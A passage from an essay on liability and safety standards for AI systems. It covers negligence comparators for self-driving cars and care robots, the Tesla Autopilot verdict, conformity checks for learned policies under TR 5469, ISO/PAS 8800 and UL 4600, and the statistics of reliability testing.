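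If a system beats the baseline, its manufacturer would owe the victims nothing. Diamantis confirmed in a Corporate Crime Reporter interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, that this holds even if a self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone. The family of the pedestrian at the red light would therefore get nothing from the manufacturer of such a system. His reason is that firms would then release all the systems that make people safer overall, and only those.

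The incentives work less well after release. If B drives 100 million miles, it causes 300 injuries. Its maker pays for none of them if the baseline is 3.1 injuries per million miles, and for all of them if it is 2.9. System A's maker is well below the baseline, so it saves nothing in compensation by fixing a fault, even when the fix is cheap. Liability would likewise give a robot maker no reason to fit the foot plate if its robots' falls were already rare.

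The baseline, a pooled injury rate, also depends on how everybody else behaves. If carers and robots all let go too early, the baseline rises, and a robot that is no worse than the rest passes. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand refused to let a lagging trade set its own legal duty, but judging robots against a pooled injury rate partly allows that.

### Finding a defect in the averages

Several legal scholars, including Geistfeld, have proposed something similar within product liability. They would judge whether an AI system is defective by its average performance, not by the single failure that hurt the claimant. Every copy has the same weights and no system will ever be free of accidents, so if each accident proved a defect, the maker would be liable for all of them. The record of the whole fleet is also natural evidence about a design.

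A court would still have to choose what to compare the system's average with, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose people cause 1 injury per million miles on motorways and 5 on rural roads, and drive the same distance on each. Their average is 3. An automated system that drives only on motorways and causes 2 injuries per million miles would beat that average, but its injury rate would be twice that of people on motorways. These figures are invented, but Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

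They also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose automatic emergency braking cuts a car's injury rate from 4 to 2, but its self-steering feature raises it to 2.5. The car looks safe next to older cars without emergency braking, but the fair comparison is with the same car with self-steering switched off, which would be safer. This is close to the usual search for a reasonable alternative design, and courts could face the same choice under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software.

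### Britain's careful and competent driver

British legislation already uses human drivers as a benchmark for automated vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

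The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, includes a draft of the principles. Ministers propose the standard of a careful and competent driver as a minimum. They regard this as higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Most of the ten principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards or taking care around children and older people. One is meant to prevent a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, since an overall average could hide such an increase.

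The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but did not include one. Britain has no large self-driving fleet to measure, and collision figures would become available only after officials had decided whether to authorise a vehicle. In its consultation, the government cites Waymo's American results, which show 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, but cautions that other operators or future British fleets may have different results.

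Driving examiners make judgements similar to "careful and competent" every day, although the phrase sounds vague. British agencies have adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. Their Dutch counterpart is considering comparing the vehicles with drivers good enough to train as examiners. Care robots could have a similar framework, since experienced carers already assess trainees learning to help people stand.

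The Act's test determines whether a vehicle may drive itself on the road, not who pays after a crash. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must generally compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, even if they can't prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and it can afford experts much more easily than an accident victim can.

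### New Jersey and liability despite reasonable care

A legislature could also impose liability without a comparator. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, describes Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026. The bill would treat chatbots as consumer products and give providers a duty to ensure that using them does not injure anyone. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot, which is very close to the wording of section 402A in the 1960s. In mid-November the bill was before the Assembly's appropriations committee and still needed several votes to become law.

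Under A5607, a certificate would not be a defence to an injury claim. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, takes almost the opposite approach. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but companies that made reasonable efforts would have a defence. Technical standards could help to show what efforts were reasonable.

Strict liability would give the robot's maker a good reason to fit the foot plate, even if no court knew that foot plates existed. But the maker would also pay for falls that nobody could have prevented, and would probably raise its prices. A chatbot provider has a similar problem, since it might earn little from the thousands who get sound medical advice and pay heavily for the few who are harmed.

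Courts may also need the comparator to decide causation. Suppose someone follows a chatbot's good recipe and cuts a finger while chopping the onions. Using the chatbot contributed to the injury in a loose sense, but few judges would make the provider pay. They would probably want to find something wrong with the answer, which requires some idea of what a good answer would be.

### What the Miami jury heard about Autopilot

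American courts are far from judging behaviour alone, as the best-known recent trial over driver assistance shows. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

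According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. An attentive human who had noticed these things would have braked, so a claim against a computer driver might have been fairly simple. But Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, and the driver, McGee, was supposed to be supervising it. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode a 45 mph limit, and the parties disagreed about whether pressing it had also disabled the automatic brakes.

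Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to a jury. Much of the evidence concerned Tesla's decisions before the crash. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane rural road. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using it.

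Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, told jurors that the manual was hard for drivers to access and that other car makers were already blocking such features on unsuitable roads. The jury also heard about Elon Musk's public statements on Autopilot, which Tesla later said had misled jurors, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

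A technical standard supported Tesla's argument. Autopilot was a Level 2 system under SAE's classification, and SAE's guidance at the time was that the driver of such a car should watch the road and respond to hazards. The jurors seem to have accepted part of this argument. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that they put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. They still ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

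The fleet's average record played a smaller part in the case. The defence law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* lists the exclusion of broad evidence about other incidents as one of Tesla's pretrial victories, although the jury did hear some of the company's crash history. A test based on averages would have made the fleet's record, and any evidence that Autopilot was safer overall, central to the case.

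In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. It also records that in July the Chamber urged the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", much the same argument that the tugs' owner made about radios. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the claimants needed experts throughout. Widen and Koopman want to spare claimants that delay and need for experts in ordinary cases.

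Shared driving would remain difficult under their plan. Koopman wants rules on effective driver monitoring and on when a person must step in, so that manufacturers cannot simply blame the person at the wheel. McGee's 23 strikeouts would be just as relevant under those rules.

### Choosing a comparator

A good average can hide failures that no reasonable person would accept. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Diamantis's test would pass these cars. The computer driver test would fail them, because an attentive person stops for a school bus. Diamantis's test addresses the total number of victims, while the computer driver test protects each victim's claim to ordinary care. The second seems more important for compensation. A regulator can look at totals before allowing a fleet onto the road, but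 a compensation claim is about the injury to one child.

Comparing a system with a human driver still requires choosing which human, because people drive differently. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries and walked away. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter article by an advocate of automated driving, explains that Waymo's supporters compared the car with a human who would have braked later and hit the child harder. Koopman's careful driver would have seen the crossing guard, the double-parked cars and the children, and slowed down before anyone ran out, so the car could pass the first comparison and fail this one.

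Some tasks have no human comparator. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues that AI researchers should aim for models that behave at least as reasonably as people do in the same domain. That standard works for driving or giving advice, but no person balances a power grid in milliseconds or holds a million conversations at once. For such tasks, Diamantis's pool would contain only machines. If a single system did the whole task, its own injury rate would be the baseline, so it could never fail. If two systems shared the task, the one with the higher injury rate would always be negligent, however safe it was.

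Developers also complain that they cannot use a verdict as a design standard, because a jury need not say how much more caution would have been enough. The Changing Lanes article warns that if every crash is treated as proof that the car should have been more cautious, companies may keep their cars on wide, empty streets. It argues that this worry is weak in the Santa Monica case, where the warning signs were obvious beforehand, and suggests fixed rules for places such as school zones and building sites. Elsewhere, it says, regulators should commit in advance to the principle that a bad outcome does not automatically mean fault.

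### The work left for standards

Those fixed rules would effectively be technical standards. A committee could write one for care robots too, such as the one-second rule for letting go. Under the computer driver approach, following such a rule would not excuse dropping someone a competent carer would have held. The rule would still give engineers a requirement to design for before any accident happened.

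Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to follow safety standards for a related reason. Deaths are rare enough that a new fleet's death rate stays uncertain for hundreds of millions of miles. Until then, they argue, following standards is one of the better reasons to expect a vehicle to be safe. A company would use the standards mainly to decide whether to release a product, and a court would need them less afterwards.

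Tests based on averages need standards for counting. Someone has to define an injury, decide which software versions count as the same system, and match the human figures to similar roads or similar patients. Without that matching, a robot maker that sold mostly to fit 70-year-olds would look safer than the carers who look after everyone else. The British draft, for example, requires that comparisons use comparable places and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

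Under strict liability, insurers would probably still ask for certificates when setting premiums, and a robot maker could use a standard to support a claim against the supplier of a bad sensor. The maker's own conduct would still matter for punitive damages. The woman could win compensation because the robot let go too early, but to win punitive damages she would also need the 40 reports of sliding slippers.

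## Whether conformity can be checked when behaviour is learned

Before a court can decide how much compliance with a standard should count, it has to find out whether the maker complied. Assessors have been checking devices like the robot's force limiter for decades, but many engineers think the usual checks do not work on the assistance policy, which let the woman go.

### Following a requirement to its test

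In conventional safety engineering, an assessor can trace any requirement to the part of the design that meets it, then to the code, and then to a test of that code. The assessor can also trace a line of code back to the requirement it was written to meet. Engineers call this traceability. If every requirement can be traced this way and each step is sound, the assessor has good reason to expect the product to behave as required even in situations that nobody tested.

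The assistance policy has a chain too, but its links are different.

| Link | Force limiter | Assistance policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Cut power above 150 newtons | Ease off once the user is steady |
| Design | A sensor and a fixed limit | A neural network, practice rises, and a reward for smooth ones |
| Implementation | A few lines of code | Weights adjusted by training |
| Test | Apply 149 and 151 newtons | Try many rises and see whether anyone falls |

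The requirement for the policy is incomplete, because nobody has defined "steady" for every user and every floor, and no identifiable group of weights implements it. An assessor could therefore find all the maker's documents in order and still have little basis for predicting what the robot will do in an untested situation. Engineers who raise this objection think the documents support a weaker conclusion than they would for ordinary software, but they need not think that the robot is dangerous or that testing it is pointless.

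The safety consultancy Adelard reached much the same view in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator. It found that detailed requirements cannot be traced into the implementation of the AI part of a system in the normal way, so assessors cannot carry out many of the checks that would usually give them confidence.

### Where the chain breaks

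A reviewer who reads the limiter's code can notice that someone typed 1,500 instead of 150, but cannot tell by looking at one of the policy's millions of weights whether it should be larger or smaller.

Test coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, also fails, though less obviously. Assessors look at it because a line that has never run may contain a mistake. The limiter's code has two branches, one that cuts the power and one that leaves it on, and two tests cover both. A typical neural network does almost the same multiplications and additions whatever its input, so a single camera image may bring coverage close to 100% while showing little about how the network handles other images.

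According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, testers of conventional software work from the structure of the problem and the structure of the program, which correspond to some degree. Most systems trained on data lack this correspondence, so many established testing techniques are inefficient or useless for them. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report's text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

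Testers would struggle to cover the possible inputs instead, because one frame of high-definition video contains over 6 million values (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). They also cannot assume that similar inputs will get similar answers. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network might give an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian, then give it only 26% in the next, almost identical frame and classify it as probably a road sign.

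If the robot recorded its sensor readings, investigators could run them through the same weights after an accident and would normally see the same decision again. That would help to rule out a computer fault, but it would not explain why the policy treated a sliding foot as a finished rise. Some techniques highlight the inputs that most influenced a decision. TR 5469 says these can help an audit, but warns that an explanation taken from some layers of a network cannot justify its behaviour by itself, since unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate it.

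Repairs are also harder to check, because retraining the policy on more examples of sliding slippers may change how the robot treats someone with a stiff knee. Adelard thinks predicting such effects is not feasible except for the simplest models.

Conventional software does not always have a complete chain either. The experts in the Toyota case found many faults in handwritten code, but they could find them by reading it. An expert who reads the policy's weights has nothing comparable to look for.

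### What an assessor can still check

The chain still mostly holds for the parts of the system around the network. The robot's computer and sensors wear out like any others, so engineers can estimate their failure rates in the usual way. The program that multiplies the weights is ordinary code, which assessors can review under existing standards. They can also use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that certain errors will never crash the program.

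Reviewers can also still check interfaces. If the camera reports distances in millimetres and the policy expects centimetres, they can find the mistake without understanding the policy's weights.

Another surviving practice is configuration control, which means keeping an exact record of every version of every part. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, recommends extending it to data and AI tools. In a lawsuit, these records could matter more than a certificate, because without them nobody can establish which weights were in the woman's robot that evening or how the maker produced them.

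An assessor can also compare the tests with the conditions of use. If the manual allows users of up to 110 kg, the tests should have included people close to that weight. For a learned component, Adelard would define the conditions of use by how often situations occur as well as by limits such as maximum weight. A policy trained mostly on people in outdoor shoes may do worse in a home where everyone wears slippers, even if the manual allows slippers.

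### The specification gap

The missing definition of "steady" is an example of what Burton and colleagues call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification they use to build it. A plainer name is the specification gap.

They trace it to three causes. The surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe fully. The system is complex and hard to predict. It also takes over decisions that people used to make, often with judgement they had never needed to write down. All three apply to the robot. An experienced carer, for example, knows when to let go but would struggle to write a rule for it.

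One of their examples is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on giving fluids and blood-pressure drugs to patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends treatment that should lead towards better states. But hospital records leave out some of what a doctor can see at the bedside, so the system could work as specified and still recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much, which no doctor would want.

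The gap also appears in the basic mathematics of training. In supervised learning, as Paterson and colleagues describe it, engineers assume that some unknown function *f* gives the right answer for every input *x*. They have only a set of examples with the answers marked. Training produces another function, *h*, and the aim is that

$$h(x) \approx f(x)$$

for new inputs as well as for the examples. A complete conformity check would compare *h* with *f* everywhere, but nobody has *f*. Adelard notes that anyone who could work out the right behaviour for every input could probably build the system without AI. Learning therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of writing a specification. As Burton and colleagues argue, it replaces that difficulty with another, which is to show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended.

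This argument is correct, but the maker can still have a useful specification without having a complete one. People can often recognise a bad result without being able to write a rule that prevents it. Nobody can define "steady" completely, but anyone watching a trial can see whether the user fell. Engineers can also write partial requirements, such as never easing off while a foot is moving, and check whether the system meets them.

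Designers can also narrow the gap by limiting the conditions in which the system is used. Car makers do this when they limit automated driving to mapped streets, or to motorways in suitable weather. The robot maker could restrict its product to users in closed shoes on hard floors. This would improve the specification but make the robot less useful to someone who gets up in the evening in her slippers.

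### Three uses of AI and three classes

TR 5469 covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. AI can carry out the safety function itself. A conventional safety function can guard a machine that AI controls. Or engineers can use AI to design a safety function.

The third use is often the easiest to check. Suppose the maker trains a network on thousands of rises and finds that most dangerous releases happen within a second of a foot moving. Its engineers could then write the one-second rule in ordinary code and leave the network out of the product, so an assessor could trace the rule like any other.

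The report then grades uses more finely, by how closely the AI is involved in safety.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions inside a safety-related system | The policy is itself responsible for preventing falls |
| A2 | Works inside such a system but cannot make its decisions | A network reports that a force sensor is drifting |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | A network helps engineers choose the delay before release |
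| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The policy's mistakes determine how often a foot-plate guard has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A network chooses the robot's greeting |

It also sorts the technology into three classes, which closely match those in the draft third edition of IEC 61508. Existing methods are enough for class I and need additions for class II. According to the report, there were no known adequate methods at the time of publication for using class III technology at any level from A1 to C. At level D the class does not matter, because the AI cannot interfere with the safety function.

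A learned model can belong to class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training, which is realistic for some simple models. Deep networks are more likely to fall into class II or III. The choice between classes II and III depends on whether the extra methods are good enough, and the first person to judge that will usually work for the maker. A claimant's expert should therefore ask why the maker put the policy in class II.

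A maker cannot strictly conform to TR 5469, because a technical report gives information and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 should add them. Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses and work alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the German standards body's entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

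The new edition of IEC 61508 will probably come out in early 2027, and its draft relies on TS 22440 for class II software. ISO and IEC have not yet published TS 22440, so a maker who claims to meet its requirements can only mean those of a draft.

### Guards that can stop the arm but not the fall

The second use in TR 5469, a conventional guard around a learned component, is the most attractive option for many machines. The maker has to prove only that the guard will prevent harm when the network is wrong, not that the network is always right. Assessors can certify the robot's force limiter on this basis.

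But the guarantee covers only the hazard the guard was built for. Adelard points out that if conventional limits keep every output safe, the system would be just as safe with a random number generator in place of the AI. With its force limiter, the robot could likewise pass its force test even if random numbers controlled the arm, but it would be useless for helping anyone stand.

The limiter might even cause a fall. A person of 70 kg weighs about 690 newtons. If she slips and a quarter of her weight lands on the arm, the force is over 170 newtons, and a limiter set at 150 newtons will cut the power just when she needs support. Unless a brake then holds the arm in place, she will fall, even though the limiter is a fully certified safety function.

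Guards work best when the machine can always reach a safe state. Switching off is usually safe for an arm that pushes too hard, but an arm that lets go too early needs to keep holding, and the guard has to act while holding can still help. Because the woman was only gripping a padded arm, no controller could have made the robot catch her once she had toppled away from it.

Engineers have a formal way to design guards for moving systems. Let *x* describe the current situation, including her posture, her feet and the force on the arm. Let *S* be the set of situations from which the arm can still keep her up, and let *g* predict what happens next if the arm takes action *u*. The guard allows the action only if

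$$g(x,u) \in S.$$

Otherwise the guard overrides the network. If the prediction is sound and *S* contains only recoverable situations, the system never leaves *S*. Physics supplies a fairly good *g* for an industrial arm moving a steel part, but for this robot *g* has to predict how an unsteady 85-year-old will react to a sliding slipper, so the guard has the specification gap too.

A foot-plate guard with the one-second rule avoids most of this because it is cautious and needs no prediction. It would probably have kept hold of the woman when her slipper moved. But TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that the machine just behaves like its limiter.

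The maker might add a monitor that switches to a cautious mode when sensor readings are unlike anything in the training data. That could help with an unfamiliar walking frame or a child climbing on the arm. But it would probably have missed this accident, because the readings that the network misjudged resembled training data from people who had almost finished standing.

ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, explains how to consider machine learning in a machinery risk assessment, but it excludes machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. The robot maker could still use it because the arm has fixed limits on speed and force, but the arm was well within those limits when the woman fell.

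### Hazards without faults, and data as a specification

Car makers met these problems early because driver-assistance systems depend on cameras and radar that can misread a scene without malfunctioning. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one. Developers following ISO 21448 reduce the risk from known conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and search for unknown ones.

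A slipper sliding on a rug is that kind of condition. A robot maker using this approach would have to keep investigating even after showing that every part worked. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so the maker did not have to follow it, but an expert could use its method to explain what a careful developer would have looked for.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, December 2024) extends both car standards to AI. It gives datasets their own life cycle, with a safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. This makes sense if the data replaces much of the written specification, because the data then needs as careful a review as engineers give written requirements.

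TR 5469 suggests what that review could cover. For each hazard, the developers should have data on the situations that cause it. The test data should cover the reasonable variations, and there should be enough of it, with enough diversity. The results should stay stable when the inputs change in ways a person would consider unimportant.

For slips, the maker might divide a rise into four phases and consider three kinds of floor, three kinds of footwear and three weight bands. That makes

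$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 108$$

combinations. An assessor can count the examples of each and find that nobody collected any of a heavy user slipping on a rug in slippers, halfway up. This is a real check, and it needs no understanding of the weights.

A full set of examples would be weaker evidence. TR 5469 states that even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. The maker would still have to test the trained policy on each combination. A committee could also have overlooked something that matters, such as poor lighting or a user holding a cup.

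### Arguing that a system is safe

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument, which is close to a safety case, for each project that uses AI in a vehicle. It does not list everything that would make the AI safe enough. It treats detailed requirements of that kind as impossible, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly.

UL 4600 takes this approach furthest. Its third edition covers autonomous vehicles, including trucks, and other products that operate without human supervision (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). It prescribes topics that the safety case must address (UL, *Intent and key principles*), including the effect of incomplete or biased data, such as training data (scope reproduced by GlobalSpec). "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility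 Engineering Technology in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, and UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows how to build such an argument for a machine learning component. Paterson and colleagues set out its six stages using a network that detects road signs:

1. Establish what the component must do for the whole system to be safe.
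2. Turn this into requirements that suit machine learning.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the training.
5. Verify the trained model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Check that it still meets the safety requirements inside the complete system.

Developers go back to earlier stages when they find a problem. For example, a failed test might show that the requirements left out bad weather and that the dataset needs more examples of it.

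AMLAS fits the robot's person detector quite well. The maker could start from the need to notice a slip, require the detector to locate both feet to within a few centimetres, and then justify its choice of training images. AMLAS fits the assistance policy less well because it is mainly for supervised learning completed before release, in which each training example is labelled with the correct answer. The policy learned by trial and error, and nobody labelled the correct force for each moment of each rise.

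When a standard requires a safety case, an assessor can check that the maker wrote one and addressed every required topic. Deciding whether its argument is convincing takes much more judgement, and is close to deciding whether the maker took reasonable care. If a legislature offered a safe harbour for compliant safety cases, courts would therefore still have to make most of that judgement, or an assessor paid by the maker would make it instead.

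Even a weak safety case can be useful in court, because it records what the maker believed before the accident. If its argument depends on users wearing shoes, the woman's lawyer can ask why a company selling robots for the home assumed that.

Adelard is more doubtful about standards that prescribe a development process. People trust conventional processes because developers use each stage to find and remove mistakes from earlier stages. If developers cannot find the mistakes in a trained network this way, following the process does less to improve the product. Adelard was writing about nuclear plants, where regulators demand unusually strong evidence, and a home robot might reasonably need less. But the same problem limits what any maker can infer from having followed the process. The IET adds that there are no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI.

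### Robots that keep learning

The discussion so far assumes that the weights stay the same after the robot leaves the factory. An assessor can then examine one version and expect every copy to match it. If the maker retrains the policy and sends out an update, the new version is also fixed, but it needs to be checked again, and not only on the cases that prompted the update, because retraining can change the robot's response to any input.

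A robot that keeps learning in each customer's home is much harder to assess. If 10,000 customers own one, there may soon be 10,000 different policies, and the maker's test report will describe none of them exactly. After an accident, investigators could not rerun the decision unless the robot had saved its weights from that moment.

In TR 5469's example classification, learning after release is possible only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. The standing-assistance policy would have trouble qualifying because, even behind a foot-plate guard, its mistakes would change how often the guard had to act, which puts it at level C. Adelard likewise thinks continuous learning is acceptable only where the system can tolerate any behaviour the AI might later acquire.

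The maker could allow limited adjustment. For example, the robot might learn how quickly its owner likes to get up, within a range of speeds the maker had already shown to be safe in every combination with its other settings. The learned policy would stay fixed, and an assessor could check the range.

### Claims a court could check

The woman's lawyer will probably receive a folder of documents, each containing a claim that the maker met some standard or followed some guidance. An expert can test some of these claims much more fully than others.

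| The maker's claim | Can a court check it? |
|---|---|
| The force limiter meets its required performance level | Yes, from the requirement, code, failure calculations and tests |
| The robot was running the approved weights | Yes, if the maker and the robot kept records |
| The training data covered the listed hazards | Largely, by inspecting the data, though the list may be incomplete |
| The safety case covers every topic in UL 4600 | Yes, but an expert must judge whether the argument is sound |
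| The policy follows TR 5469 | Only loosely, because the report sets no requirements |
| The arm never eases off within a second of a foot moving | Yes, if a conventional guard enforces the rule |
| The policy eases off only when the user is steady | No, except in the cases that someone tested |

The word "validate" can mislead a court. In functional safety it means showing that a system meets its safety needs in use, but in machine learning it often means checking during training whether the network has stopped improving. A maker could truthfully report that it had validated the policy when it had only decided when to stop training. TR 5469 has a note on this difference, which would help a lawyer prepare to cross-examine the maker's engineers.

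The last row of the table matters most to the woman, and no document in the folder can settle it. The maker can make a more modest claim, such as that it tried the policy on 2,000 slips and the arm held on every time. A court can check that those trials took place and that the robot had the same weights as the policy tested. How much the trials prove depends on how the maker chose the slips and how rare a fall needs to be.

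## How much testing a safety claim needs

If nobody can check the assistance policy against a complete specification, a standard could require the maker to measure how often the arm lets go too early. Testers can measure this without understanding the policy's weights. But the rarer the failure, the more testing it takes to show that it is rare.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the maker stages 2,000 slips and the arm holds on every time. Let *p* be the probability that the arm lets go during a slip. If *p* is the same for every slip and the slips are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A high value of *p* would make such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, testers rule out any value that would give it less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

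$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After testing 2,000 slips in which the arm never let go, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the arm lets go in fewer than about 1 in 670 slips.

The same reasoning works for hours of use. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the bound is

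$$\lambda < \frac{3}{t}.$$

"95% confidence" means that a robot with too high a failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the robot is safe enough.

To show a failure rate below one in a million per hour, the least demanding rate in the SIL 2 band, the maker needs about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years. A fleet would take much less time, even if each robot worked only an hour a day.

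| Claimed limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, running constantly | 10,000 robots, an hour a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 10 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 8 years |

These figures assume that the arm never fails during the test. If it fails once, the maker needs about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million to support the one-in-a-million claim.

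The maker can save time by testing only the dangerous moments. If users slip about once every 500 hours of use, 3 million hours contain about 6,000 slips, which a laboratory could stage in a few months. But this works only if the 500-hour figure is right, the staged slips resemble real ones, and the arm never lets go for some other reason.

### From aircraft software to driving miles

Engineers did this arithmetic for aircraft long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

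Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one experimental program, the trend suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The exception they found was a system that receives only one input a day. If testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing is enough. Staging slips also lets testers run cases faster than they arise in use, though a staged slip takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

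In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running 1,000 more without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running a million. They concluded that anyone who is confident of very high reliability after a test of practical length must have been confident before it, and needs good reasons for that earlier confidence.

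In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined the same problem for self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 mph. Some deaths will eventually occur, and estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

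### What large fleets have shown since

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo's fleet, its successor, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page. In a June post, Waymo (2026) put the total through March at just over 220 million. At the pace implied by those two totals, the fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months.

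Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require and counts them regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It adjusts the human figures for unreported minor injuries but leaves the figures for serious crashes unadjusted, which if anything makes human drivers look safer. The company also publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

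But the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they do not show how Waymo compares with the careful driver whom some lawyers would use as the legal test. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for careful drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re gets a little closer by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent car models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over about 25 million miles.

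Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in this respect. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would be only just convincing. For this reason, Waymo does not yet report deaths separately. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

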